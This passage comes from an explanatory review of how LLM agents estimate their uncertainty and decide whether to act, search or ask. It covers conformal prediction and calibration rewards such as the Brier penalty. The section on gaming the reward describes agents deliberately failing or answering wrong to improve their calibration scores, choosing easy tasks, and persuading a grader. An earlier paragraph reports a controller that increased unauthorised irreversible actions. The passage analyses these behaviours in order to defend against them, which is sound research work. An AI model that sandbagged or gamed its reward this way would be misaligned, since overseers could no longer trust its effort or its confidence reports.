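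Such a pilot is still needed when the monitor has a statistical guarantee. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives rules that limit how often a monitor interrupts good runs, but it doesn't establish whether interrupting a run improves it. A warning may also come too late for a person to help, such as after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

### Acting, searching or asking

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller to choose among several kinds of action. At each decision point in ToolSandbox, the set of tool-use tasks, the agent could ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The paper presents escalation to a person as part of the same problem, but the main experiment did not include that option.

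The researchers copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take a different permitted kind of action for one turn in each copy, and then let the original agent finish. They scored each of the 3,115 outcomes as task success minus a penalty for the interaction, and minus a further penalty if the agent took an irreversible action without authorisation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to predict these three quantities and to rank the options.

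When the controller stayed in charge for whole runs, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered its benchmark score by 0.071 out of 1. The researchers then returned control to the agent permanently once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.034 above the original agent's. On 89 new families of tasks, the gains were 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but intervals computed by resampling whole families include zero for the two smaller agents.

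There is little evidence that the gains came from good judgments about uncertainty. A fixed schedule of actions with a similar rate of overrides was not clearly worse than the trained controller. The controller chose to ask the user at only 0.36% of decision points. Liu and colleagues also tested it on 24 pairs of situations. In one situation of each pair, a search would find a missing fact, and in the other, only the user knew it. The controller preferred searching in both situations of every pair. Unauthorised irreversible actions also became more common, and Liu and colleagues say that the result concerns competence, not safety.

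The training labels were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A supplementary test on τ²-bench did include handing over to a person, and the controller chose it at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers had cut the trial runs short, and the benchmark scores any conversation that stops prematurely as zero. A handover ends the conversation properly, so it was the only action that could score above zero. Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the controller from this test.

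### Asking when several actions are plausible

Another approach keeps a set of plausible actions and asks for help when the set holds more than one. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 method by Ren and colleagues, which does this for robots. It uses conformal prediction, the technique that also filters doubtful claims from long answers. A typical version for single decisions works as follows:

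1. Collect 99 situations in which someone has identified the right action, and record the probability that the model gave to that action in each.
2. To keep the right action 90% of the time, use the 10th lowest of these probabilities as the threshold.
3. In a new situation, keep every action whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, take it. Otherwise, ask.

With a threshold of 0.15, if the booking agent gives Stansted 0.70 and Heathrow 0.20, it keeps both and asks the traveller. If it gives Stansted 0.90 and Heathrow 0.06, it books Stansted. The ranking argument behind the filter for long answers applies here too, so the agent keeps the right action 90% of the time if the new situation is exchangeable with the old ones.

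That figure covers all situations, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts alone half the time and all the misses occur in that half, only 80% of its unassisted actions are right. The method also requires someone to choose the 90% target by weighing the harm from mistakes against the burden of answering questions.

The guarantee weakens as a run gets longer. If the error rate is at most $\alpha$ at each step, the best general upper bound on the chance of an error somewhere in $T$ steps is $T\alpha$. For 20 steps at 10%, this bound is 200%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 10% requires an error rate of at most 0.5% per step, and the method then needs at least 199 calibration situations before it can exclude any action.

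Even the rate for a single step may not hold, because each step depends on earlier ones. An agent that searched the wrong week faces choices that never arose in the calibration data, so its situation is no longer exchangeable with those in the data. One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, recording the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action in each run. The guarantee then covers all steps together, but it holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. The agent also asks more questions, because the threshold is based on each run's least certain step.

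### Rewards that favour guessing

All these decisions use confidence that training may have distorted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, which is higher than the score for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

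The paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then positive exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t$ = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, as in the booking example.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, stated such a scoring rule in the prompt, without any training: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked the model for its confidence and added general principles about truthfulness. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 70%. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would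 have been right. A model that applied the 70% threshold with calibrated confidence would have got at most 30% of its answers wrong. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better, with 32% wrong.

### Making the true probability the best report

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier penalty, $(q-1)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward and its derivative are

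$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dq} = 2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q)$$

The derivative is positive when $q < p$ and negative when $q > p$, so the best report is $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the supporting passages so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on that set and on six others. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC:

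| Training | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness with Brier penalty | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC at chance, as would a model that always stated 100% confidence. The Brier penalty corrected most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only to 0.34, so the reward had a much larger effect than the prompt. On mathematics problems, training with the penalty cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, although the separate classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones better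 (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67).

Researchers have since adapted such rewards to agents. Xuan and colleagues noticed that under the Brier reward, a right answer at 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong answer at 0%. They worried that this overlap would make training unstable, so they designed a reward that gives right answers at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0. A fixed bonus for being right doesn't change which confidence maximizes the expected reward, but their formula also allows separate weights for the penalties on right and wrong answers, and unequal weights can change it. If the penalties are quadratic and the one for wrong answers has twice the weight, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 43%.

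For household tasks, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* combined rewards for choosing the reference action, using the right format and stating calibrated confidence. Six forms of calibration reward gave results too similar to rank. In three runs with the training algorithm PPO, noisy early updates made the confidence output collapse to a constant. For robots, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) extended the Brier score to success predictions made throughout a run. For long answers, the claim-level training by Liu and Wang described earlier improved calibration on open-ended requests but worsened it on biographies.

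### Ways to game the reward

If the reward consists of the Brier penalty alone, a model might score better by deliberately answering wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence gets the maximum of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this flaw.

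Their combined reward removes the incentive only if the Brier penalty is not too large relative to the reward for correctness. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward for honesty becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so deliberate failure again earns a higher expected reward. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score causes the same problem when $p$ is below about 0.65, even though that score is also proper.

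An agent that forecasts its chance of success early in a run could also fail on purpose to match its forecast. If it forecasts 30%, the Brier penalty alone would give it −0.49 for success and −0.09 for failure. Adding the reward for correctness raises the score for success to 0.51 and leaves failure at −0.09. For any forecast $q$, success scores $2q$ more than failure, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose. At a forecast of zero it gains nothing by succeeding either, but the margin that Xuan and colleagues added deals with that case.

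In long runs, adding up the penalties for each forecast can reward failure more than success. If the agent forecasts a 30% chance of success ten times and the reward subtracts a full Brier penalty each time, failing earns 3 points more than succeeding. Averaging the ten penalties makes success earn more again.

Choosing easy tasks is harder to prevent. An honest agent has an expected reward of 0.90 on a task with a 95% chance of success and 0.25 on one with a 50% chance, so it should prefer the first if it can choose. It could also give a vaguer answer, such as "in the 1890s" instead of an exact year. Damani and colleagues' proof compares answers to a given question, so it doesn't cover a choice of questions. Developers can assign the tasks, specify how precise the answers must be and give a reward of zero for declining. The expected reward for an honest attempt, $p^2$, is never negative,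 so declining is then never better than attempting. The reward therefore doesn't teach an agent when to decline a dangerous task, and a developer still has to add a threshold based on how bad failure would be.

The model also learns to predict the grader's verdict, which can differ from the truth. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the highest-scoring confidence for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 62%. More seriously, a model that learns to persuade the grader raises its pass rate and its reward, and its confidence can remain perfectly calibrated against the grader's verdicts. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this. Developers need better graders, and people have to check samples of the answers that pass.

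A scoring rule also doesn't guarantee calibration on new kinds of task, because the model receives rewards only on its training tasks. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the six other sets. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. But AUROC was nearly the same on the other sets as on HotpotQA, so recalibrating on a small labelled sample might again be enough. A correction fitted on one kind of task can do harm on another. When Vasudev and colleagues moved their failure predictor from question answering to household tasks, the temperature setting from question answering made it intervene too rarely, and the uncorrected version usually did better.
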